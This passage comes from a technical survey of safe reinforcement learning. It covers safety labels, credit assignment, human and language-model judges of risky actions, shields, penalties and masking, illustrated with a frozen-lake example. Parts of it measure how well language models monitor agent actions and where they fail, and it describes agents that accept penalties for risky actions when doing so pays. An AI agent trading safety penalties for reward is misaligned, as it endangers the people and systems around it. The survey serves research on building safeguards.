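leaving out smaller logarithmic factors. A is the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. The final policy may earn up to ε less than the best safe policy, and δ is the permitted chance of a larger shortfall. The other three factors measure how varied the agent's possible routes are (d_Π), how slowly labels shrink the disagreement (d_θ) and how complex the candidate functions are (d_VC).

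The bound on the number of labels grows with log(1/ε), while the bound on the number of episodes contains a term that grows with H⁴/ε. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies that term by 100 but the bound on labels by only 3, so most of the extra work falls on the agent rather than the person.

Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE in a small simulated environment with five-step episodes. Over 7,000 episodes, SABRE needed labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered, took no unsafe actions and learned a near-optimal policy. A standard algorithm without safety labels ended with similar rewards but took many unsafe actions while learning.

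The proof requires error-free labels, which the simulated labeller always gave. Suppose that the true limit for ramps is 20° and the owner carelessly calls a 26° ramp safe. Every remaining candidate now has a limit of 26° or higher, so all of them classify 22° as safe. The robot drives down 22° ramps and never requests the label that would expose the error. A badly chosen F causes a similar problem. If a wet 12° ramp is unsafe, no candidate based only on slope can represent this. Bennett and colleagues call the dependence on a correct F and a known safe policy a major limitation.

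### One label for a whole run

A person can watch a whole run and label it once instead of judging each action. An algorithm must then work out which actions made the run unsafe, a problem known as credit assignment.

In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) have an evaluator label a run unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. Every state-action pair in the run gets the run's label. The algorithm then marks a pair as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe runs than in safe ones.

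On the non-slippery lake, suppose two runs go right from tile 0 and then down into the hole at tile 5, while a third goes right from tile 0 but reaches the goal. The pair (tile 1, down) appears only in unsafe runs, so the algorithm marks it correctly. The pair (tile 0, right) appears in two unsafe runs and one safe run, so the algorithm marks it too, which is a false alarm. Two more safe runs that begin by moving right would remove that mark.

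If the labels are correct and the data include every pair, the algorithm's only possible errors are false alarms, because an unsafe pair never appears in a run labeled safe. But correct labels require the evaluator to judge actions, not results. On slippery ice, moving left from tile 1 leads into the hole only one time in three. An evaluator who looks only at whether the player fell will label many runs with that move safe, and the algorithm may not mark the move as unsafe.

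Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, assign blame by degrees. Their method, TraCeS, trains a neural network to estimate the probability that a run is safe as a product of one score per step:

P(safe) = p₀ · p₁ · … · p_{T−1}.

Each score lies between 0 and 1 and shows how much the estimate changed at that step. If the estimates after three steps are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.19, the scores are 0.95, 1 and 0.2, so the third step gets most of the blame.

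TraCeS was tested on 12 simulated control tasks. A run counted as unsafe if it had more than 25 small violations, but the network was given only the final label for each run or part of a run and had to infer both the violations and the limit. The resulting policies kept the average number of violations below 25 in all 12 tasks. Their rewards were often close to those of a method that was given the true violations (43.2 against 46.6 in one navigation task), although the gap was larger for a simulated running robot (2,373 against 3,008).

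These results are impressive given how little information the labels carry, but a script supplied the labels. In the eight tasks of the main comparison, training used about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled runs. At ten seconds each, 5,000 labels would take a person about 14 hours, and few people could tell by eye whether a run had 24 violations or 26.

The scores also can't replace U, because they depend on earlier events in the run. Blame usually peaked just after the total passed the limit, with smaller peaks at other violations. A designer who used the scores to mark individual pairs might mark the action that broke the limit and miss 25 identical ones before it.

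Chirra and colleagues resorted to labeling single steps in their hardest tasks. Their robots touched small obstacles only briefly, and in the driving scenarios an untrained agent was so dangerous that almost every longer segment would have been unsafe. They too used a script as the evaluator, and they recommend experiments with real people.

The choice of runs to label also matters. In one test, *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) trained a classifier on labelled runs and used it to select recorded behaviour for an agent to imitate. With 50, 100, 200 and 400 labels, the agent was safe on 11, 12, 11 and 13 of 15 tasks, respectively, and which tasks were safe depended on which runs were labelled.

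People can also judge which action made a run unsafe. In *DreamGuard* (2026), a paper on software agents, a language model suggested which action was the first that would cause concrete harm in each unsafe run without reliable labels for single steps. Two people then checked the choice. If the record didn't show clearly where the danger began, they kept only the label for the whole run.

### How accurate are the judges?

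People are good at recognising harm that they have watched happen. In *WAtcher*, Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) labelled short stretches of robot motion using recorded physical events, such as collisions and dropped objects. Two people who labelled the same motions from video agreed with these labels in 95.7% of 300 random cases. Most disagreements were about grazing contacts. *SafeStage* (2026) reports similarly close agreement on 240 robot videos, and warns that viewers may miss brief contacts or small gaps.

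Such figures can overstate how well people label actions, because researchers sometimes remove the difficult cases. In *SafeCasa* (2026), two annotators watched 600 robot runs and added notes to 80, for example because the danger was ambiguous or the run contained several unsafe behaviours. The final set of human labels excludes those 80 runs.

Predicting harm is a different task, and there is little evidence on how well people do it. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026), five annotators judged the planned paths of self-driving cars. The three who were researchers on the project labelled more consistently than the other two, who had trouble imagining the motion from a drawn path and foreseeing threats. Two people are too few to establish much. In *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators labelled 4,939 actions on websites by risk. They could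 revise a label after seeing what the action did, because some consequences become apparent only then.

A labeller's confidence may not help to find the mistakes either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people who oversaw AI agents writing code. Their confidence was much the same on every task, while their success at finding defects varied widely. They judged whole tasks, not single actions, but the result suggests that rechecking only the labels people feel unsure about could miss mistakes.

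Researchers have tested language models more thoroughly. Shan and colleagues gave ten models camera images, a robot's state and about one second of proposed motion, and asked for the probability of a hazard. Of the 300 motions, 100 were hazardous. Balanced accuracy averages the share of hazards detected and the share of safe motions passed, so random guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Hazards detected | Safe motions flagged | Balanced accuracy |
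|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 71% | 25% | 73.0% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 73% | 28% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 73% | 33% | 70.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 48% | 16% | 66.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35% | 8.5% | 63.3% |
| GPT-6-Astra with extra information | 86% | 24% | 81.0% |

The errors suggest that the models can identify harmful outcomes but often fail to predict where a motion leads. In one group of questions, a robot made the same cut with a knife each time, and only the position of a person's hand differed. Eight models detected every hazardous case, but seven of those eight also flagged at least 86% of the safe ones, because they reacted to the knife rather than to the hand's position.

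The extra information in the last row included a predicted image of the outcome, a drawing of the gripper's path, the labelling rules and a few examples, and each addition helped. A small classifier trained on recorded outcomes reached about 94%, but its lead nearly disappeared on unfamiliar tasks.

Software agents present a similar difficulty. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that models often classify a destructive command as dangerous when asked about it directly, but miss the same danger in a concrete sequence of actions. They did better when the sequence was first rewritten as an abstract description. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, leading models of early 2025 recognised fewer than 60% of high-risk web actions. Further training on the human labels raised one small model's recognition rate from 20% to 76%.

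More recent models still make many errors of this kind. *OSGuard* (2026) tests how well models judge single computer actions before they happen. The best model had an F1 score of 0.76 for unsafe actions, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of unsafe actions caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

Skill at explaining accidents is a poor guide to skill at preventing them. In *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), models supervised software agents in a simulated back office. A supervisor saw each irreversible action, such as a refund, before it took effect and could replace one action per run. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at finding and repairing the decisive mistake in a run that had already failed, but it was the weakest of the five live supervisors.

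One response is to design the learning algorithm for unreliable labellers. *GAINS* (2026) presents a method that learns from inconsistent human interventions. The method estimates a range of results for each action and chooses actions by the worse end of that range. It reduced unsafe exploration compared with earlier methods. But reducing harm is a weaker aim than producing sound labels, which must include every unsafe pair.

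Even a good labeller will rarely meet that standard. The slippery lake has 25 unsafe pairs, and someone who misses each one with probability 5% catches all 25 only 0.95²⁵ ≈ 28% of the time. If a second person labels the lake independently and the designer marks every pair that either of them calls unsafe, the chance of catching all 25 rises to about 94%, but there are also more false alarms.

That improvement depends on the two people making different mistakes. The language models in Shan and colleagues' test often made the same mistakes. At least eight of the ten missed the same 26 hazards, and averaging the probabilities from all ten gave a balanced accuracy of 69%, lower than the best model alone.

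## Can the labels be learned from recorded transitions?

Labels from rules or human judges depend on someone predicting what an action can do, whereas recorded transitions show what happened, including outcomes nobody predicted. Each record contains a state s, an action a and the state s′ that followed. A log from the slippery lake would soon contain the sideways slips that the two-line rule left out.

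The simplest learner marks as unsafe every state-action pair that has led into a hole. It never marks a safe pair as unsafe, because one recorded fall proves that the action can cause a fall in that state. Its only error is to miss unsafe pairs that have not yet caused a fall, and sound labels must not miss any unsafe pair.

### What a clean record proves

A label of 0 means that an action has no chance of causing harm, and no number of harmless trials can prove this. If the action causes harm with probability p, the chance of n harmless trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten in a row happen less than 2% of the time when p = 1/3, but 99% of the time when p = 0.001. However large n is, a small enough risk could still go unnoticed.

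*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a coin that has so far shown only tails. If heads has any chance at all, then with probability 1 it will eventually come up; otherwise it never will. A finite number of tosses can't settle which is true, so without further assumptions data give no guarantee about what happens in the long run.

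The usual repair is to assume a minimum probability, p_min, for every transition that can occur. An action that can cause harm then does so with probability at least p_min, and n clean tries overlook this with probability at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. For p_min = 0.01 and a 5% chance of error, the engineer needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

which means 299 samples of the pair. If the 5% has to cover all 44 pairs on the lake together, each pair gets a 44th of it:

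n ≥ ln(0.05/44) / ln 0.99 ≈ 674.6,

or 675 samples per pair. The same calculation gives the other entries in this table:

| What the 95% confidence covers | p_min = 0.1 | p_min = 0.01 | p_min = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label of one pair | 29 | 299 | 2,995 |
| The labels of all 44 pairs | 65 | 675 | 6,777 |
| All 704 possible transitions | 91 | 951 | 9,548 |

Ruling out rare outcomes takes many samples, since a p_min ten times smaller requires about ten times as many per pair. Covering more pairs increases that number much less. The last row is the most useful for a designer because it shows that learning the transition graph takes only about 1.4 times as many samples per pair as learning the one-step labels, and the graph also yields the propagated labels. An engineer who writes labels by hand has good reason to avoid specifying the graph, but one who can sample every pair might as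 well learn it.

The engineer can stop testing a pair at its first fall, because one fall shows that the pair is unsafe. On the lake with the default slip, the whole procedure then takes about 12,900 samples and 25 falls, one for each unsafe pair.

### Where the minimum probability comes from

Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, estimate an agent's chance of reaching a goal in an environment they can only sample. Their algorithm needs either the transition graph or a bound on the minimum transition probability. Earlier algorithms with comparable guarantees could take longer than the age of the universe on models with a handful of states, while this one often gave reasonably precise results within minutes. *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (2022) argues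 that knowing such a bound is a fairly light and realistic assumption in many settings, compared with knowing the whole graph.

The single number is shorter to write down, but whoever supplies it is making a claim about the rarest possible outcome of any action in any state. The designer of a game or a communication protocol can often read the number off the specification, but nobody can do that for a delivery robot on a public street.

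A p_min that is too high makes the labels unsound. Suppose the ice is less slippery than before, so each sideways slip has probability 0.001, but the engineer still assumes a p_min of 0.01 and takes 675 samples per pair. Sixteen pairs are unsafe only because of slips. For 14 of them, the chance of seeing no fall is 0.999⁶⁷⁵ ≈ 51%. For the other two, up and down on tile 6, it is about 26%, because a slip to either side ends in a hole. On average, the labels miss between seven and eight of the 16 pairs, despite the stated confidence of 95%.

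### Bounding the risk with intervals

A designer who tolerates some risk can also use the log to estimate how likely each transition is. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, does this with Clopper–Pearson intervals, which turn a count into a range that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence. If the agent tries the action "left" 30 times on tile 1 and falls 10 times, the 95% interval for the probability of falling is 0.17 to 0.53. With 100 falls in 300 tries, it is 0.28 to 0.39.

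The method then computes a worst-case risk β for every state. It is 1 for an unsafe state, and for any other state it satisfies

β(s) = min over actions a of [max over P of Σ P(s′) β(s′)],

where P can be any distribution over next states that fits the intervals for (s, a). For left on tile 1, the worst case after 30 tries is a 53% chance of an immediate fall. After 300 tries it is 39%, and the true figure is 33%. More data therefore makes the shield less restrictive, while the confidence in its safety stays the same.

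Intervals don't remove the original obstacle, because even if no try has ended in a hole, the interval for that outcome still extends above 0. When the graph is unknown, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add up the lower bounds for all the successors seen so far. If the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is too small for another transition. This test can need far more data than the simple count. With three equally likely successors and p_min = 0.01, the lower bounds must add up to more than 0.99, which takes roughly 77,000 samples even at only 95% confidence per interval.

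They compared four shields:

| Shield | What it starts from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Known model | the true probabilities | the reference for safety and reward |
| Point estimates | observed frequencies, treated as exact | high rewards, but often less safe than required |
| Intervals, known graph | samples and the transition graph | met the safety requirement; rewards rose with more data |
| Intervals, unknown graph | samples and p_min | the same, but needed a minimum number of samples to establish the graph |

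The tests used two versions of each of three environments. In the first, an agent keeps a media player's buffer from running empty without using the fast connection too often. The second is a 15 × 15 grid with bombs, where the agent slips with probability 0.1. The third is a small Pac-Man game with one ghost. The required probability of staying safe ranged from 50% to 99%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues took between 10 and 20,000 samples of each pair and set the overall confidence of the intervals to 95%.

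A shield built from point estimates can treat a risky action as perfectly safe, because an action with a 10% risk causes no harm in ten tries about 35% of the time. The interval shields avoided this error, but they sometimes couldn't be built when there were too few samples. In the slippery version of Pac-Man, the intervals were at first so wide that no policy met the safety requirement in the worst case.

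The experiments are too small to confirm the stricter limits. Each setting had three random seeds and 15 evaluation episodes. A policy with a 10% risk per episode has no accidents in 15 episodes about one time in five, and a policy that exactly meets a 5% limit has at least one accident more than half the time. The main support for the interval shields is the proof that they keep the risk below the limit whenever the intervals contain the true probabilities.

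A 95% interval has its 5% error rate only if the number of samples is chosen in advance. An engineer can easily break this condition accidentally by recomputing the interval as data comes in and stopping once it is narrow enough. Kueffner and colleagues find this mistake in most earlier work on sampling unknown MDPs. They show that for some standard intervals, a stopping rule can make the final interval wrong with probability 1. Their remedy is a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals whose error rate is the probability that any of them is wrong, however long the series gets. It also uses data more efficiently, and their tool needed on average a fiftieth as many samples as the previous best tool.

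### Pairs that nobody has tried

The data for the interval shields came from a simulator that could sample every state-action pair. A robot that learns while operating starts with no data, so its designer has to decide how to label pairs the robot hasn't tried.

By the superset argument, the cautious choice is to mark every state-action pair as unsafe initially. But the agent then has no permitted action, so it collects no data and the marks never change.

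In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) therefore handle untried actions differently during and after training. During training, their shield treats an untried action as leaving the level of safety unchanged, so the agent can try it. The final shield treats untried actions as leading to an unsafe state. This approach allows some harm during training, which Tappler and colleagues accept as unavoidable.

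Describing each tile by its terrain and the pits next to it, instead of by its position, reduces the number of falls needed to learn the labels, because a fall on one tile is then evidence about every similar tile. On the 4×4 lake, this would reduce the 11 tiles to six descriptions and the 25 unsafe pairs to 16. This approach assumes that tiles with the same description behave alike, so a patch of unusually smooth ice would need its own terrain type.

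In 24 slippery grid worlds, the shields helped most where the route to the goal ran close to pits or the map was large. On the largest map with walls, shielded agents reliably found the goal in all 30 repetitions after about 18,000 episodes, while unshielded agents were still inconsistent after 30,000. Shielding made hardly any difference in eight grids where the pits were further from the best routes. In the grids where the route ran beside pits, both kinds of agent fell in constantly at first, because the first shield allowed every action.

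Even the final rule doesn't make the labels sound. It marks only actions that the agent has never tried, and a single move left from tile 1 avoids the hole two times out of three. The pair then loses its mark even though it is unsafe. Keeping the mark until a pair has 675 clean samples would restore the p_min guarantee, but somebody would have to take those samples while the action was still forbidden.

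### Learning from damage

If an agent has to cause some harm in order to learn, it should learn as much as possible from each accident. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, give the agent a damage signal d, separate from the reward, which is 1 if the last transition caused harm and 0 otherwise. The agent keeps a table B(s, a), called a barrier function, that starts at 0 for every pair. After each transition from s to s′, it updates the entry:

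B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − d) + max over a′ of B(s′, a′).

If a transition causes harm, the middle term is log 0, or −∞, and the pair is marked permanently. The last term is −∞ only if every action in the next state is already marked. Marks therefore spread backwards from accidents, as they do in the algorithm that produces the propagated labels, but the agent uses observed transitions instead of a known graph.

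On the slippery lake, the agent first has to fall once after each of the four actions on tile 6. After that, a single slip from tile 10 to tile 6 is enough to mark the action it took on tile 10, without another fall. If the agent never repeats a marked action, it falls at most 25 times. It can mark the 15 additional pairs that only the propagated labels cover without falling.

In a later paper, Castellano and colleagues bound the average number of samples needed to find every unsafe pair, if the agent can sample any pair it likes:

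E[T] ≤ (L + 1) · (|S||A|/ρ) · log(|S||A| + 1).

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and ρ, like p_min, is a lower bound on the transition probabilities. The lag L is the longest the agent may have to wait for damage after an unsafe action. On the lake it is six steps, from tile 0 through tiles 4, 8, 9, 10 and 6 into a hole. With ρ = 1/3, the bound is about 5,600 samples. Castellano and colleagues describe the bound as loose.

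The agent can run this algorithm without knowing ρ. In that case it is still guaranteed to mark every unsafe pair eventually, but it can't tell when it has marked them all. An action that causes harm once in 1,000 tries, for example, stays unmarked for 1,000 tries on average.

A table of this kind also requires a manageable number of states. The safety critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, from 2020, replaces it with a neural network that estimates the probability of failure, Q(s, a), and can generalise to states it hasn't seen. To make the estimates pessimistic, they train the network to minimise

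α · (average Q of the recorded actions − average Q of the policy's own actions) + ½ · (average squared prediction error).

The first part raises the estimated risk of actions that the policy favours but that rarely appear in the data. This is a softer form of the rule that untried actions are unsafe. It discourages unfamiliar actions without forbidding them all, so the agent can still explore.

The guarantee is also weaker. With high probability, the chance of failure after each update stays below the tolerated level plus error terms that shrink as the agent collects more samples and as its policy updates get smaller. If the designer also lowers the tolerated level over time at the right rate, the total number of failures grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Even with the tolerated level set to 0, the simulated robots failed quite often early in training, when the network's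 estimates were still poor. The average number of failures per episode dropped below the chosen limits after about 500 episodes.

### Learning where actions lead

Safety critics are still in use, as in the 2026 receding-horizon critic for walking robots described earlier. But a critic has to learn both which states are harmful and which actions lead to them from the same accidents. In two recent methods, the designer instead supplies the test for harm, such as a minimum distance from an obstacle, and the agent learns only to predict the next state, with a margin for error.

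*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction with its uncertainty, which is large where the model has little data. The designer supplies a simple backup controller and a controlled invariant set, a set of states in which this controller can keep the system indefinitely. For a cart that balances a pole, this set could be a range of positions and speeds close to upright and at rest.

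Before each step, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took its proposed action once and the backup controller then took over for N steps. The prediction gives a region for the system's state at each of these steps. If every region lies within the safe states and the last one lies inside the invariant set, the agent may act. Otherwise, the backup controller acts. This handles momentum, because an action is allowed only if the system can still recover afterwards.

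The designer chooses a permitted risk for each step, such as 1 in 100,000, and the risks add up over an episode. The resulting bound depends on the model being well calibrated, meaning its predicted uncertainty covers its errors. Early in training, the model was sometimes poorly calibrated, and the agents broke the safety limits. At the end of training, Goodall and Belardinelli measured a safety probability of 1.000 in all ten simulated tasks. In one obstacle course, a method that only limits expected cost earned more reward (34.2 against 22.9), but none of its episodes was safe.

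The method still needs considerable prior knowledge. Guaranteeing that a controller stays inside its invariant set requires some knowledge of the dynamics, even if the rest of the system is unknown. For a hopping robot, Goodall and Belardinelli derived the controller from the simulator's own equations. The robot stayed upright and earned the full bonus for doing so, but the invariant set was small and the shield overrode the learned policy at every step.

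*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) considers robots whose mass, friction or other properties change from one episode to the next. Its model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions learned in advance and recalculates the weights from the latest transitions. An adaptive form of conformal prediction, the method that set the alarm threshold for the watched robot in the previous section, calculates a margin Γ from recent prediction errors. Γ is meant to be large enough that the true error exceeds it at most a fraction δ of the time.

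The shield scores each action by subtracting 2LΓ from its predicted safety margin, where L limits how fast the margin can change with the state. It allows an action if the score is positive. If L = 1 and Γ = 0.1 metres, an action predicted to leave 0.5 metres of clearance scores 0.3, so the shield allows it. An action predicted to leave 0.15 metres scores −0.05, so the shield rejects it even though the predicted clearance is above zero. If no sampled action has a positive score, the shield takes the one with the highest score.

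Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

δ + ε̄(1 − δ),

where ε̄ allows for situations in which the shield can't find a safe action. They set δ to 2%. Even if a safe action is always available, the bound allows an average of 20 unsafe steps in every 1,000, so it is a long way from the zero tolerance of U. It also takes for granted that the margin covers the prediction errors as often as intended.

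In tests with simulated cars and simpler robots, the shield combined with a modified training objective gave a better balance of reward and safety than six other methods. This held for values of friction, mass and gravity outside the training range, even though the other methods received the true values as inputs. One of the six relied on learned estimates of future cost, much like a safety critic, and did badly on every task.

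### Must harm happen first?

The methods differ in what they promise and in whether somebody has to get hurt, or something broken, before they work:

| Method | Guarantee | Must the data include harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting clean samples | all labels correct with a chosen confidence, if p_min is right | yes, once for each unsafe pair |
| Interval shield | risk below a chosen limit, with a chosen confidence | yes, if the sampling covers unsafe actions |
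| Marking untried pairs (Tappler and colleagues) | none during training | yes |
| Barrier function | finds every unsafe pair in a finite time on average | yes |
| Safety critic | limited probability of failure after each update, with high probability | yes |
| Gaussian process with a backup controller | risk below a chosen limit, once the model is calibrated | no |
| Conformal shield | limited average share of unsafe steps | no |

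The last two methods can work without examples of accidents because the designer has already specified what counts as one. For example, a robot that has learned on an empty floor how far it slides when it brakes can predict a collision with a wall it has never touched. The other methods, as described here, learn about an unsafe action by observing what it leads to, and for some actions the only outcome to observe is an accident.

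In practice, the accidents usually happen in a simulator, where they do no damage. The grid with bombs has 225 cells and five actions, so sampling each state-action pair 20,000 times would take 22.5 million moves, too many for a physical robot. Kwon and colleagues also rely on simulation. Before their shield can operate, they train their model on 1,000 recorded episodes of 1,000 steps each. They collected these episodes by running a policy, trained with a standard algorithm, without a shield.

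Learning only the motion also has a weakness, because the data come mostly from places where nothing goes wrong. If the floor is wet only beside the wall, braking distances measured elsewhere in the room are too short there. A Gaussian process is more uncertain in states unlike those in its data, but only if the state includes whatever makes them different. The unfamiliar area near the wall gets a wide margin if the state includes position, but if it includes only speed and distance to the nearest obstacle, the model can't distinguish wet floor from dry and the margin stays narrow.

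## How do the labels constrain training and deployment?

A table of labels affects an agent only if a designer builds it into how the agent learns or acts. The designer can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent takes a marked action, install a safeguard that blocks marked actions before they reach the environment, or examine the policy and prove that it never selects a marked action.

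| Use of the labels | Can the agent take marked actions in training? | What must run at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | yes | the policy alone |
| Safeguard | no | the policy and the safeguard |
| Certificate | yes, unless a safeguard stops it | the policy alone |

### Penalties

With a penalty, the agent trains on the modified reward

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − c · U(s, a),

where the designer chooses the number c. Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can use this reward without changes. The hard part is choosing c, because an agent that maximises r′ will accept the penalty whenever it can earn more by doing so.

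The slippery lake shows how badly this can go. Under the policy with the best chance of reaching the goal, the player takes marked actions only on tile 6, and each of them leads to a fall with probability 1/3. The player falls in 3/17 of episodes, so it must take 3 × 3/17 = 9/17 marked actions per episode on average. Without discounting or a step limit, its expected total is

14/17 − 9c/17,

which is above zero as long as c is below 14/9, or about 1.56. Staying in the top row forever earns exactly 0. With c = 1, a penalty as large as the reward for reaching the goal, a perfectly trained agent still sets out and falls in about 18% of episodes. With c = 2, it never leaves the top row. No value of c makes the crossing safer, because the same route is the best one for every c below 1.56.

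Penalties also take effect only after the agent has tried the marked actions. In the Atari experiments of Saunders and colleagues, the agent that was penalized but not blocked never stopped causing catastrophes.

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, compared penalties with masking, which removes forbidden actions from the agent's choices. Their agents harvested resources in a simple strategy game, where an order is invalid if, for example, it goes to a square with no unit on it. They tried penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per invalid move, and also tested what happened when they removed the mask after training. Each result is an average over four training runs:

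| Map | Reward, best penalty | Reward, mask | Reward, mask removed after training | Invalid unit choices per game, mask removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 150 |

Penalties worked only on the smallest map, and even there the result depended on the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 0.01 the agent learned the task, but with a penalty of 1 it stopped making invalid moves and earned no reward. On the largest map, usually only about two of the 576 squares hold a unit that the agent can command, so a random choice is valid about once in 288 tries. A penalised agent therefore receives many penalties before its first reward, and the easiest way for it to avoid them is to do nothing.

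These moves were invalid, and an invalid order only wastes a turn, so the experiment measures how well an agent learns under each method, not how safe it is.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, survey safeguards that guarantee safety in both training and deployment. They sort them by what happens to an unsafe action:

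- Masking sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero before the agent chooses, and rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1.
- Replacement lets the agent choose freely, then swaps an unsafe choice for a safe action. The new action can be random or come from a failsafe controller, a simple program that is known to be safe.
- Projection swaps an unsafe choice for the closest safe action.

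Take tile 1 of the lake without slipping, where only down is marked. Suppose that the agent's network strongly favours down, and that the failsafe action is up, into the edge of the map:

| | Left | Down | Right | Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Masking | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Random replacement | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Failsafe replacement | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

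Masking preserves the relative probabilities of the safe actions, so right remains twice as likely as left. Random replacement makes these probabilities more even, which encourages exploration. The failsafe version sends the player into the wall most of the time. Projection is not in the table because it needs a measure of distance between actions, and none of the other moves is "closest" to down. Projection suits continuous actions such as speeds and steering angles.

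All these methods need at least one safe action in every state the agent can reach. On slippery ice, a mask based on one-step labels would leave the player on tile 6 with no allowed action. Krasowski and colleagues therefore count an action as safe only if every possible next state also has a safe action. The propagated labels are based on this condition.

The methods also differ in how much checking they require. Masking discrete actions requires checking every action in the current state, while a failsafe controller has to supply only one action. Projection requires solving an optimisation problem at each step. Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors could make this problem unsolvable, so projection needed a backup too.

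### What the comparison found

Krasowski and colleagues tested the safeguards on a pendulum and on a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane and must hover at a fixed point despite disturbances. They gave every method the same set of safe states and used five learning algorithms with ten training runs each. None of the safeguarded agents violated the safety condition.

On the pendulum, most combinations ended with about the same reward. The differences were clearer on the drone. These are the rewards after training for three of the five algorithms. Values closer to zero are better. PPO and TD3 are widely used learning algorithms, and "discrete" means the agent chose from a fixed list of actions.

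| Algorithm | No safeguard | Random replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

Replacement did best on average over all five algorithms, and Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the designer already has a suitable controller to build on. The ranking is not very stable, though, since each of the three methods comes first in one row of the table. In the discrete PPO row, the standard deviations are about 0.15, so much of the gap could be chance. Masking was also at a disadvantage with continuous actions because their version can use only a box-shaped set of safe actions with the same centre as the full action set. It therefore excludes many safe actions when the true safe set has another shape.

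The unsafeguarded agents in the first and third rows had violation rates of about 0.95 after training. The discrete PPO agent had no violations and the highest reward in its row. An agent can therefore sometimes learn to be safe by itself, but Krasowski and colleagues could not have known before training that this one would.

A less obvious choice had a larger effect than the type of safeguard. When the safeguard overrides an action, the learning algorithm still needs a record of what happened, and the record can name either the proposed action or the executed one. With random replacement and discrete PPO, the results were:

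| What the record contains | Reward | Share of steps overridden |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed action | −0.13 | 2% |
| The proposed action, with a penalty for the override | −0.11 | below 1% |
| The executed action | −0.42 | 82% |

PPO assumes that it learns from actions chosen by its own current policy. Recording the executed action instead of the proposed one breaks that assumption, and the PPO agent kept proposing unsafe actions throughout. Algorithms that can learn from another policy's actions, such as TD3, were much less sensitive to this.

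Adding a penalty to the safeguard gave the best results overall in these tests. The main weakness of a penalty alone is that the agent can accept it and take the risk anyway. The safeguard removes that option and guarantees safety whatever the value of c, so the penalty only has to discourage the agent from relying on the safeguard.

### Why projection makes learning harder

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) explains why the penalty helps projection in particular. Suppose a robot near a wall may drive at no more than 2 metres per second. If it proposes 2.1, 3 or 10, projection reduces the speed to 2 each time, and the robot receives the same reward. The paper calls this *action aliasing*. The agent can't learn from the reward that 2.1 was much closer to the limit than 10.

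How much this matters depends on where the designer puts the projection. They can treat it as part of the environment, so that the agent learns about its effects only through experience, or make it the last layer of the policy network and let the training algorithm differentiate through it. The second option gives the algorithm an exact description of the safeguard, but raising the proposed speed from 3 to 3.1 still leaves the executed speed at 2, so the derivative is zero and the network receives no signal to change its proposal. With several action dimensions, the signal disappears only in directions where changing the proposal doesn't change the executed action.

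Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable performance is the same for both designs. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the projection was part of the policy. A penalty proportional to the size of the correction restores the missing information. At 0.1 per metre per second, the three proposals above would incur penalties of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.8. With a suitable remedy of this kind, the design with projection in the policy matched or outperformed the other in a range of environments. This weakens the earlier advice against projection, since part of its poor performance came from a problem that designers can correct.

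### When the safeguard is switched off

A safeguard has to keep running after training because the agent may have learned nothing about the actions the safeguard blocks. In Huang and Ontañón's test on the 16 × 16 map, agents trained with a mask and then run without it chose an invalid unit 165 times per game, in games of at most 200 steps.

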